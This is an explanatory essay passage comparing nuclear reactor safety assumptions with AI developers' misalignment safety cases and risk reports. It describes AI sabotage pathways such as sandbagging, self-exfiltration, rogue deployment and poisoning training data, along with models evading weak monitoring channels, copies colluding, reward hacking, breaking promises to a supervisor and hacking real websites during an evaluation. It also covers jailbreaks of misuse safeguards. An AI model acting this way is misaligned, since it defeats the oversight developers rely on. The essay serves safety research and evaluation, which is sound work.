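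The requirement to cope with larger breaks also follows from the new rule's limit on added risk. Companies could use the rule to change their plants, for example by increasing their power, but these changes could add no more than one in a million a year to the frequency of core damage. Suppose larger breaks happen once in 100,000 years. Giving up all protection against them would add ten times the permitted amount, so emergency cooling would still have to work in at least 90 per cent of these breaks.

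Critics of an earlier version wanted something close to this. In 2006 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended against issuing that version because it did not sufficiently assure defence in depth for the largest breaks. In 2007 the Commission told its staff to strengthen this protection. The staff completed a revised rule in 2010, but it never took effect. The 2026 proposal would require leak detection and the inspection of a sample of welds in the largest pipes, while the industry is looking for ways to inspect pipes less often.

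One reason for the new proposal, that companies want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, deserves more scepticism. In a 2006 test in Norway, more than 40 per cent of the fuel, which had been used for an exceptionally long time, turned almost to powder, and a large amount escaped through a split in the cladding. The NRC expects that realistic assumptions about large breaks would eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated escape of fuel. But the fuel would be no less likely to crumble, and companies would be using up some of the margin that had covered crumbling fuel in the 1980s. This may be acceptable if the realistic calculation is right, but its accuracy would matter much more.

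Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh wants to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He said in July that the Commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### The release from a melted core

Regulators have already replaced another stipulation, the amount of radioactive material that escapes from a melted core. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission published TID-14844, a method for calculating how far a reactor should be from the public. Analysts had to assume that the core immediately released fixed fractions of its contents into the containment, but they did not have to explain how the core had melted. The amount, form and timing of such a release are called the source term.

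Over the next three decades, researchers heated fuel samples, studied how the released material behaved, and built computer models of severe accidents. They also had evidence from Three Mile Island, where nearly all the released iodine stayed inside the plant. In 1995 the NRC published a new source term based on this research, in a report called NUREG-1465. For a pressurised water reactor, the main differences are:

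| | 1962 | 1995, as used in design calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Noble gases, such as xenon | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Iodine | 50 per cent, half of which soon sticks to surfaces | 40 per cent |
| Caesium | 1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Form of the iodine | Treated mainly as a gas | At least 95 per cent particles |
| Timing | All at once | Over about 1.8 hours |

The research reduced parts of the assumed release but raised the figure for caesium thirtyfold, so the 1962 release had not been a bounding case for every substance.

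The changes in form and timing affected equipment design. If iodine is a gas that appears instantly, engineers need charcoal filters to catch it and valves that close within seconds. If it is mostly particles that emerge over an hour or more, water sprays can wash much of it out of the air, and some settles by itself. At plants where the NRC has approved leak-before-break, analysts may also assume that the release begins after 10 minutes instead of 30 seconds.

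Since 1999 the NRC has let existing plants adopt the new source term if they apply for a licence amendment and show that the resulting doses stay within limits. Analysts still have to assume a badly damaged core, and may credit only safety-grade equipment with reducing the release. The NRC had research to support better release fractions, but didn't treat it as a reason to stop assuming the accident.

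Developers of advanced reactors want to go further and use a mechanistic source term. They calculate, for particular accidents, how much material leaves the fuel, how much the coolant and other barriers retain, and how much reaches the environment. The fixed fractions from 1995 describe the melting of ordinary water-cooled fuel, so they would make little sense for coated particles or fuel dissolved in molten salt. According to Power Magazine, the 2026 proposal would replace some of the wording for water-cooled reactors with language that suits mechanistic source terms.

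A mechanistic source term is only as complete as the list of accidents it is based on. Developers can test their fuel in a furnace, but such tests can't show whether they have overlooked a way for air to reach the core. They also have far less operating experience than the owners of existing plants. The NRC therefore has good reason to keep requiring an analysis of a substantial release, as it proposes to do, even when a developer calculates that no credible accident would cause one.

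### What justified each change

In each case, engineers had a model of the mechanism and tests to support it, and regulators kept some other assumption in case the model was wrong.

| Assumption replaced | Main evidence | What designers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whipping pipes and jets (1987) | Fracture tests, crack calculations, leak detection | The full break, for emergency cooling and containment |
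| Pessimistic analysis of the largest breaks (proposed 2026) | Expert estimates, newer fracture models, operating records | The full break, with realistic conditions |
| Fixed release from a melted core (1995) | Fuel experiments, accident models, Three Mile Island | A badly damaged core |
| Standard release for advanced reactors (under way) | Fuel tests and models for each design | A substantial release |

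The evidence about pipes depends on the plant's condition, so it can go out of date. A missed inspection may weaken it, as may an increase in power, which can raise the temperature and flow of the coolant. Under the 2026 proposal, companies would therefore have to check every later change to the plant. They would also have to report the weld inspection results to the NRC within 120 days of the end of the shutdown in which they inspected the welds.

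The NRC also applies the evidence only to the reactors it came from. The expert panel did not consider newer designs such as the Westinghouse AP1000, which may use different materials and pipe layouts. The proposed transition size therefore doesn't automatically apply to these designs, and the reactors' owners would have to justify a size of their own.

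## Assumed and analysed failures in today's AI safety cases

Developers of the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants have begun to write something close to safety cases. One of their main worries is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims they did not intend. Engineers can measure how fast a crack grows in a steel pipe, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how training might give a model harmful aims, so the developers have had to assume some things they would presumably rather have analysed.

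The idea of a safety case comes from other industries. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues discussed how companies could use safety cases in their own decisions and how governments could use them in regulation.

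Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this on a real model in 2025. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment once a model became capable enough, and Anthropic practised on Claude Opus 4, which had not reached that point. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says it is called a "risk report" because it describes the existing risk instead of arguing that the risk meets a level fixed in advance. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) adds that people in other industries expect a safety case to rest on rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety does not have. The name is accurate, but it leaves open whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic took up that question in February 2026, when it argued that its AI development passed a cost-benefit test for society.

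### Three arguments that depended on each other

Anthropic first planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model would be too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not intend to, and that staff would notice and stop it if it tried. According to Bowman, this plan didn't quite work for current models.

The argument from capability was already doubtful for simple kinds of sabotage, because unmonitored models could do a fair amount of harm. The argument from alignment almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden harmful intentions, but he couldn't rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make one act out of character. Anthropic knew roughly what oversight it needed, but neither it nor its competitors had all of it in place.

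The three arguments could also all fail for the same reason, which reactor engineers call a common-cause failure. Anthropic (2025) relied on fairly simple monitoring and behavioural tests largely because Opus 4 was bad at hiding what it was doing. If each argument independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is good at hiding things, and this would defeat all three arguments, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 1,000.

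### Nine harmful acts

Anthropic replaced the three arguments with a few dozen smaller claims and a list of nine risk pathways. Each pathway begins with an act of sabotage that could later lead to a catastrophe, and Anthropic gives reasons why Opus 4 was unlikely to cause one that way.

| Harmful act | How often the model would have to misbehave | Difficulty of the hardest step | How far lack of motive reduces the risk |
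|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work on safety research ("sandbagging") | Often | Low | Strongly |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Sometimes | Moderate | Strongly |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Rarely | Low | Moderately |
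| Copying itself out of the company and running independently | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Running inside the company without permission | Sometimes | High | Moderately |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varies | Varies | Moderately |
| Sabotaging decisions in a major government | Often | Moderate | Strongly |

The last column depends mainly on how often the model would have to misbehave. A single harmful act might need only one strange conversation. To misbehave often, in unrelated conversations, the model would need an aim that stayed the same across them, and Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to have one.

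Anthropic explains how the act in each of the nine pathways could lead to harm, but it discusses how the model would develop a tendency to do such things only once, for all nine together. The most likely source it identifies is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted, for example by writing code that passes a test and does nothing else. Anthropic found some reward hacking in Opus 4 and took steps to reduce it. It then checked whether the model had merely learned to conceal the cheating, in which case the model should have mentioned cheating less in its written reasoning while still cheating in its code. Anthropic found that the mentions and the cheating rose and fell together, which suggests that the reduction was real.

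The argument therefore includes the nine acts without working out what would cause them. The NRC stipulates that a cask falls, but Anthropic mostly asks whether each act will happen and concludes that it probably won't. This is closer to calling a failure not credible. Anthropic couldn't put a number on the probability because its staff did not agree on one.

Two parts of the pilot do work like a stipulated failure. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and measure whether it can complete both without being caught. The researchers supply the motive, so the test doesn't depend on where a real one might come from. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance.

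The other example is sandbagging, where Anthropic supposed that the model did poor work on purpose and estimated the damage. Because people took part in every critical step of its research, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. As with the storage tank and its wall, the estimate applies whatever the reason for the failure, but it relies on people doing much of the work. Anthropic expected that to change, and by February 2026 it was using a newer model internally in some settings without a human operator.

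### Whether the list stands for everything else

Anthropic calls its nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high confidence about catastrophic sabotage in general. It expects nearly all of the risk to come from one of these pathways, or from a similar one that the same safeguards would address. Bowman says the team kept refining the list until it felt reasonably confident of this.

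This is a weaker claim than the bounding condition for a hypothetical reactor accident. Acts of sabotage have no common scale of severity, so nobody can single out one as worse than all the rest. Anthropic claims only that the unlisted acts resemble the listed ones in the ways that matter for its safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed the list. In 2025, leaking secrets was the pathway it could rule out least well, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. Anthropic left this pathway out in February 2026 and kept the other eight in August. Dropping it may be reasonable, but the change shows how much the list depends on judgement.

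Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August made the sufficiency of the list a separate claim, the seventh of eight. The blogger thezvi disputes this claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* with a comparison to machine learning. Researchers test a model on examples kept out of its training because they can't infer much about new examples from a good score on familiar ones. Likewise, Anthropic has spent a long time thinking about how to stop these eight acts in particular, so stopping them all would be weak evidence that it could stop a ninth that nobody thought of.

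This objection is strong against safeguards designed for one pathway, such as security measures that stop a model from copying itself. It is weaker against general evidence. If behavioural tests correctly show that a model has no lasting harmful aims, that result also applies to acts missing from the list. A gap in the list therefore matters less if Anthropic has to rely less on safeguards for particular pathways.

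### Looking for causes in training

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, said more about causes. It argued that training gave the model little reason to develop dangerous aims, because the tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how far it encouraged power-seeking or broad ambitions in the world. The grader failed to score a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This is a real attempt to examine a mechanism, though nobody has shown what a score of 18 means for the finished model.

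Researchers at Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a model whose harmful aim was consistent or well hidden. One model misbehaved in some settings but not others. To build one with a single hidden objective, they had to use heavy-handed methods, then train it further so that it would not readily confess. These experiments resemble fracture tests, in which engineers break a pipe to learn what it takes. However, the researchers mostly used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and a stronger model might become misaligned with less intervention.

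Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous aims, but explicitly assumed that the model might still, on rare occasions, behave badly in unfamiliar situations that nobody had tested, including some relevant to the eight pathways. This is the clearest stipulated failure in the company's reports. Anthropic gives no cause for it and relies on safeguards to limit the harm.

But Anthropic also assumed that such failures would be "relatively rare", and a safeguard that works against rare failures may not work if they are common. Anthropic itself had found a reason for caution when Vending-Bench 2, a test not meant to measure alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the company had not expected from the results of its main alignment tests.

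The argument from capability had meanwhile become harder to make. In 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. Opus 4.6 was good, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. When told to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, it also did so significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic found this concerning but did not think it significantly undermined the other conclusions.

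### A formula for the remaining risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the update's rating of the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

By August, Anthropic was dividing the expected harm from misalignment into parts:

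total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

It divided the first part again, into misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each of these,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

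The formula is true by definition, so the accuracy of its result depends entirely on the inputs. Anthropic supports these with verbal judgements such as "low" and "very unlikely".

The inputs also affect each other. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has widespread, undetected misalignment, and safeguards normally let through a tenth of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001 of the total. But such a model must already have passed the company's tests, so the safeguards may be less effective against it than usual. If they stop nothing, the expected harm is ten times larger. thezvi makes this objection, and Anthropic partly allows for it by claiming only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in this case.

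The report also depends heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at working covertly. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The pilot had the same weakness, but Anthropic has now stated it openly, so reviewers know which claim to examine first.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
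| Main models | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| Pathways | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| What might make a model act | Misaligned goals, lasting or momentary | Lasting goals, occasional goals, or innocent mistakes | Misalignment that emerges by itself or that someone engineers |
| Rating of misalignment risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |

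Anthropic explained the higher rating in August by citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In one case that thezvi describes, an evaluation unintentionally gave models internet access, and there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which is a problem because its argument relies on noticing misbehaviour.

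Leaving out innocent mistakes also narrowed the question. A model that carelessly corrupts a training run could do as much damage as one that does so deliberately, and thezvi argues that much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental. Engineers who assume that a function is lost don't usually have to ask whether anyone intended the loss, but Anthropic's definition depends on the cause, because an act counts only if the computation behind it was misaligned.

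### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of these documents. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal review team agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a revised version from Anthropic.

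In May, METR was less favourable about another part of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk that AI could automate research and speed up technical progress dangerously. Anthropic rated this risk very low because it judged Opus 4.6 to be far from able to automate such work fully. The report gave the subject about 5 pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a safety case is supposed to show that it is.

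METR reviewed the August version of the same argument with much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. The disagreement matters because an early warning is useful only if people recognise it.

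The review of the August misalignment argument was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the developer's account can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they are poorly placed to find a failure that the developer missed.

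METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It concentrated on "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission or control. This covers fewer kinds of harm than Anthropic's list. Repeating the assessment at several companies could build up an operating record like the one reactor engineers use, although one month at four companies is only a start.

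### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind has also relied on models' limited capabilities to address misalignment. Phuong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that a model can't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, unless it has certain skills. They built five tests of whether a model can reason about and get around oversight, and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings. None of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either skill.

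In this argument, the researchers don't need to explain where a harmful aim comes from, because they can assume the model has any aim and assess only whether it could succeed. In that respect, the argument is a purer use of stipulation than Anthropic's pathways, which depend heavily on the model not having harmful aims.

DeepMind's argument can fail if the tests underestimate the model, as Anthropic feared its own tests might, or if the harm does not require the skills that the researchers measured. Anthropic rates each act of sandbagging as easy, and Bowman doubts capability arguments about simple sabotage in general. DeepMind's argument is therefore more convincing about elaborate schemes than about a model that repeatedly does slightly worse work than it could. It also has to be made again for each new model, since a new model may have the skills that earlier ones lacked.

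### Deriving failures instead of listing them

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argued in March 2026 that AI safety cases depart from established assurance practice. Anthropic's choice of pathways illustrates one difference. Safety engineers normally search for hazards with a method that another team can repeat, such as failure modes and effects analysis. Anthropic's team instead debated a list until they were satisfied with it. The discussion may have been thorough, but an outsider can't tell from the list which possibilities the team considered and rejected.

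Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes a more systematic search. STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For every control action on the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe:

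| Question | Example: staff can pause a model |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | The model keeps running after it has sabotaged an experiment |
| What if someone takes it when they shouldn't? | The model stops halfway through an urgent security repair |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | Staff pause the model after other teams have relied on the false results |
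| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | Staff restart the model before they understand what went wrong |

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action. Staff might fail to pause the model because an alert went to the wrong team, or because nobody knew who had the authority. Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of an AI safety case and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

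Anthropic's team asked some of the same questions without using STPA. Bowman says that most of the work was finding out who would see a strange action, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This took conversations with hundreds of people. The team discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. With STPA, they would have had a reason to ask about permissions from the start and a record of what they had asked.

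However, STPA doesn't explain how training produces a harmful aim. Engineers can write "the model pursues the wrong goal" as a cause of an unsafe action, but they still need experiments like Anthropic's to learn how likely that is. The results also depend on how engineers draw the system. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concerns misalignment that spreads between running copies of a model after release. Redwood found that Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model did not mention this. Anthropic did discuss it for Mythos, but Redwood thought Anthropic had not properly accounted for it in its overall risk assessment. Engineers will probably miss this spread too if they draw all the copies as a single box labelled "the model", but if they draw several copies that can send each other messages, they have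 to consider what happens when a message is harmful.

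## Whether the engineering conditions hold for AI

An AI developer could assume that every safeguard against misuse fails, or that its model is misaligned for unknown reasons. Engineers make similar assumptions about reactors and buildings, so it is fair to test both AI assumptions against the six conditions for an acceptable assumed failure. The assumption about safeguards meets the conditions as long as the model isn't very dangerous. There is a good reason to assume misalignment, but that assumption is much harder to bound.

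### Assuming that every safeguard fails

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers, and close the accounts of people who persist. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around these measures. A developer can avoid having to predict jailbreaks by assuming that no safeguard works and asking how much harm the unprotected model would add. American nuclear companies do something similar when they set the probability of a common-cause software failure to 1.

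*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer may be able to argue that a model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk "even without mitigation".

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to break into a certain kind of computer network. Without AI, 1 per cent succeed, and with help from the unprotected model 1.1 per cent would. The developer has decided in advance to accept no more than 5 extra break-ins a year. If s is the share of the added harm that gets past the safeguards, then

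extra break-ins = s × 1,000 × (0.011 − 0.010) = s × 1.

Even if s is 1, its highest possible value, the model adds one break-in a year. The safety case is complete without a study of how the safeguards might fail, because the result would not change the decision.

The calculation still depends on things other than safeguards. If people hear that the model is helpful, more of them may try. 1,500 attempts would produce 16.5 break-ins instead of 10, and the extra 6.5 would exceed the limit. The developer therefore has to estimate how many people would try if the model had no protection, rather than how many try now.

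Capability tests may also underestimate what the model can do. A model that refuses to answer during a test still has a safeguard switched on, so its score doesn't describe the unprotected model. In 2024, Anthropic sketched precautions for a hypothetical developer. The developer's staff would read the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model had tried and, where possible, train the model on the test itself. They would also test models of several sizes, because a sudden drop in a bigger model's score might mean that it was underperforming on purpose.

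### When the safeguards need analysis

Suppose a later model raises the success rate to 11 per cent. With 1,000 attempts a year, it would add 100 break-ins, twenty times the limit. The developer now knows that its safeguards must prevent at least 95 per cent of the added harm, but not whether they do, because the calculation gives the same result whether its filters are excellent or it has none.

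At this point the assumption no longer meets the first condition, because people can study safeguards by attacking them, and the results would affect the decision. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a developer could use such a study. A red team, a group playing the part of attackers, tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. Testing everything together is often impractical, so the team can test the parts separately and combine the results.

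The developer then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", along with capability tests and an account of who might attack and how. The uplift model estimates how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse. Suppose the red team needs 100 hours to get past the safeguards, and this much effort would prevent 97 per cent of the added break-ins. The AI model would then add 3 break-ins a year, which is within the limit.

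But one person could spend the 100 hours and post the method online, where others could copy it in five minutes. The safeguards would then fail for all these users at once, just as identical software can fail in every channel of a reactor's protection system. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep measuring the risk after release. AISI suggests repeated tests or payments to people who report jailbreaks, and expects the developer to improve the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

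The uplift model still forecasts human behaviour, which the EPA declined to do for drillers at Yucca Mountain. The forecast is easier here, since it covers months instead of millennia and the developer can correct it as evidence comes in. But the estimate of who would give up doesn't become more precise just because the red team's figure is precise.

### Why a developer might assume misalignment

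Developers have a better excuse for not analysing misalignment, because researchers still get surprising results when they try to cause it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with very different results. In one, from 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and its ideas for making money involved theft and violence.

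In August 2026, Qi and colleagues reported an experiment at Anthropic in which they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many such tasks are faulty or impossible, so a model can learn to cheat on them. This version cheated often, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It did behave worse on other tasks when the researchers told it they would grade it and made the grader clearly visible.

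Bad behaviour spread widely in one experiment and stayed mostly within graded tasks in the other. Until researchers can predict which will happen, a developer can't calculate how a new training run will affect a model's aims. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the model has harmful aims and ask whether the remaining protection would be enough.

In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic assumed that a developer couldn't rule out that its model was able to sabotage the organisation's work, hide its behaviour until release, and undermine the systems monitoring it. The developer had to show that its protections would hold against a model trying to defeat them, or that the model was aligned well enough not to try. Anthropic judged that none of its three sketches fully succeeded. One difficulty is that such a model might also sabotage the tests used to check it, whereas a storage cask tips over the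 same way whether or not engineers are measuring it.

### Harm without a fixed inventory

A reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains, but no comparable quantity limits the harm an AI model could do. That harm depends on the model's skills, which developers measure imperfectly, on its tools and permissions, on how many copies are running, and on how much people rely on its work.

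The second condition, that the assumed case must bound the cases it replaces, is therefore very hard to meet. A developer can stipulate that the model sabotages one important experiment, but can't easily show that no other act would be worse.

The developer can partly make up for this by limiting what the model can reach. If an AI agent can read only one code repository, has no internet connection, and can spend at most $100, these limits cap the direct harm it can do, whatever its aims. They don't cap the harm from a hidden flaw in code that the agent writes and someone later installs. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove the limits, since an agent with more access can do more useful work. The developer therefore has to recalculate the maximum direct harm each time it gives the agent a new permission, and check that the agent has only the intended access.

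### A failure that looks for the weakest point

Suppose a company checks an agent's work through ten review channels. Nine of them catch 99 per cent of sabotage, but one catches only 50 per cent. If sabotage were spread evenly across the channels, the company would miss about 6 per cent of it. If the model always used the weak channel, the company would miss half. The average catch rate measures the company's protection against accidents, but it is little guide to its protection against a capable opponent.

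Engineers who use notional removal find a structure's weakest spot because they test every supporting member, even though column failures do not target that spot. A red team can similarly try every channel and find the weak one before the model does.

A red team can't list every possible form of sabotage the way engineers can list a building's columns from its drawings, and a more capable model may find one that the team missed. The red team's result is therefore most convincing for a model that is clearly less skilled than the team. Even a more capable model would have to know which channel is weak to exploit it, which may be difficult if it remembers nothing from one conversation to the next.

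### Protection that depends on the cause

The third condition requires the protection to work in the same way whatever the cause. Some limits on access meet this condition, but other safeguards work only against certain kinds of misalignment.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts classic schemers with "fitness-seekers", a group that includes models that care only about the reward for their current actions. Different running copies of a fitness-seeker generally don't share a goal, and many would be satisfied with modest resources. Suppose a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first. If both care only about their own reward, the second has a reason to report the first when the developer rewards reporting, but if they secretly share a long-term aim, they may cooperate.

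Redwood considers fitness-seekers more likely than schemers and easier to defend against, although it expects wildly superhuman fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk. Stipulating that "the model is misaligned" is therefore incomplete, as is stipulating that "the tank empties". The developer also has to state whether copies of the model cooperate, how often they misbehave, and how well they hide it.

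One of Anthropic's sketches depends on the cause in a different way. The hypothetical developer looks inside the model for patterns of activity linked to deception or harmful plans, and ends the session if the most worrying ones appear. The developer checks this method on three models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, which it considers representative of the most plausible kinds of misalignment. If the real model is misaligned in some other way, those checks may not apply.

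That sketch also shows how a precaution could create a new hazard, which the fourth condition is meant to prevent. If the developer used the detector's results in training, the model might learn to avoid setting off the detector rather than lose the harmful tendency. The sketch therefore keeps the detector out of training.

### One flaw behind several arguments

Anthropic's original three arguments could all have failed for the same reason, and even a small chance of this matters a great deal. If a developer has three independent arguments, each with a probability of 0.1 of being wrong, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.001.

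Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one cause defeats all three. If each argument still has a 0.1 chance of being wrong overall, it must fail for its own separate reasons in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. The probability that all three are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501, or about 0.05.

That is fifty times what it would be if the arguments failed independently. The beta factor is 0.5, meaning that half of each argument's failures come from the shared cause. A fourth argument with the same weakness would therefore barely reduce the total chance of failure, but halving the chance of the shared flaw would nearly halve it.

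A model's ability to recognise tests is one possible shared flaw, but it doesn't always make the model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about whether and how someone is testing them. To the researchers' surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use, so the tests still provided some information.

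A current assessment at OpenAI shows what more varied evidence could look like. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models scheme, place a team of six inside the company for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
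- Strong tests and red teams do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A model that recognised oversight and kept its plans out of its written reasoning could undermine the last three claims together. The claim about training is less vulnerable to such a model, because Apollo can check it partly from the training tasks and their rewards.

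Access to that evidence is now in dispute. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, accused OpenAI of withholding promised access and reducing the audit's scope to part of one model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how serious the restriction is.

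### Measuring one cause of misalignment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

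Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy of the same model on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed to finish their task.

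| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

Later in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied a coding version of it to a model that Redwood had trained to cheat. The gap averaged 86 points for that model and 33 for the unmodified one.

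The size of the trend varied between tests, and safety training might change the result for a released model. The measurement is still useful, as a measurement of wall thickness is, because a developer can repeat it and see which way the result is moving. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. It also warns that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, since more training may only teach the model what a particular grader rewards.

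### How traits spread in training

Other researchers are working out why a trait becomes more common when nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can identify from the model's output, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s).

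Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and w is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's outputs refer to the grader, and that one training step makes these outputs 1.18 times as likely and the others 0.98 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.18 − 0.1 = 0.018, so the share rises to 11.8 per cent. If the relative advantage stayed the same, even a trait that began in one output in a million, where testers could easily miss it, would appear in half of them after about 75 steps. A trait that appears in no outputs at all can't spread in this way.

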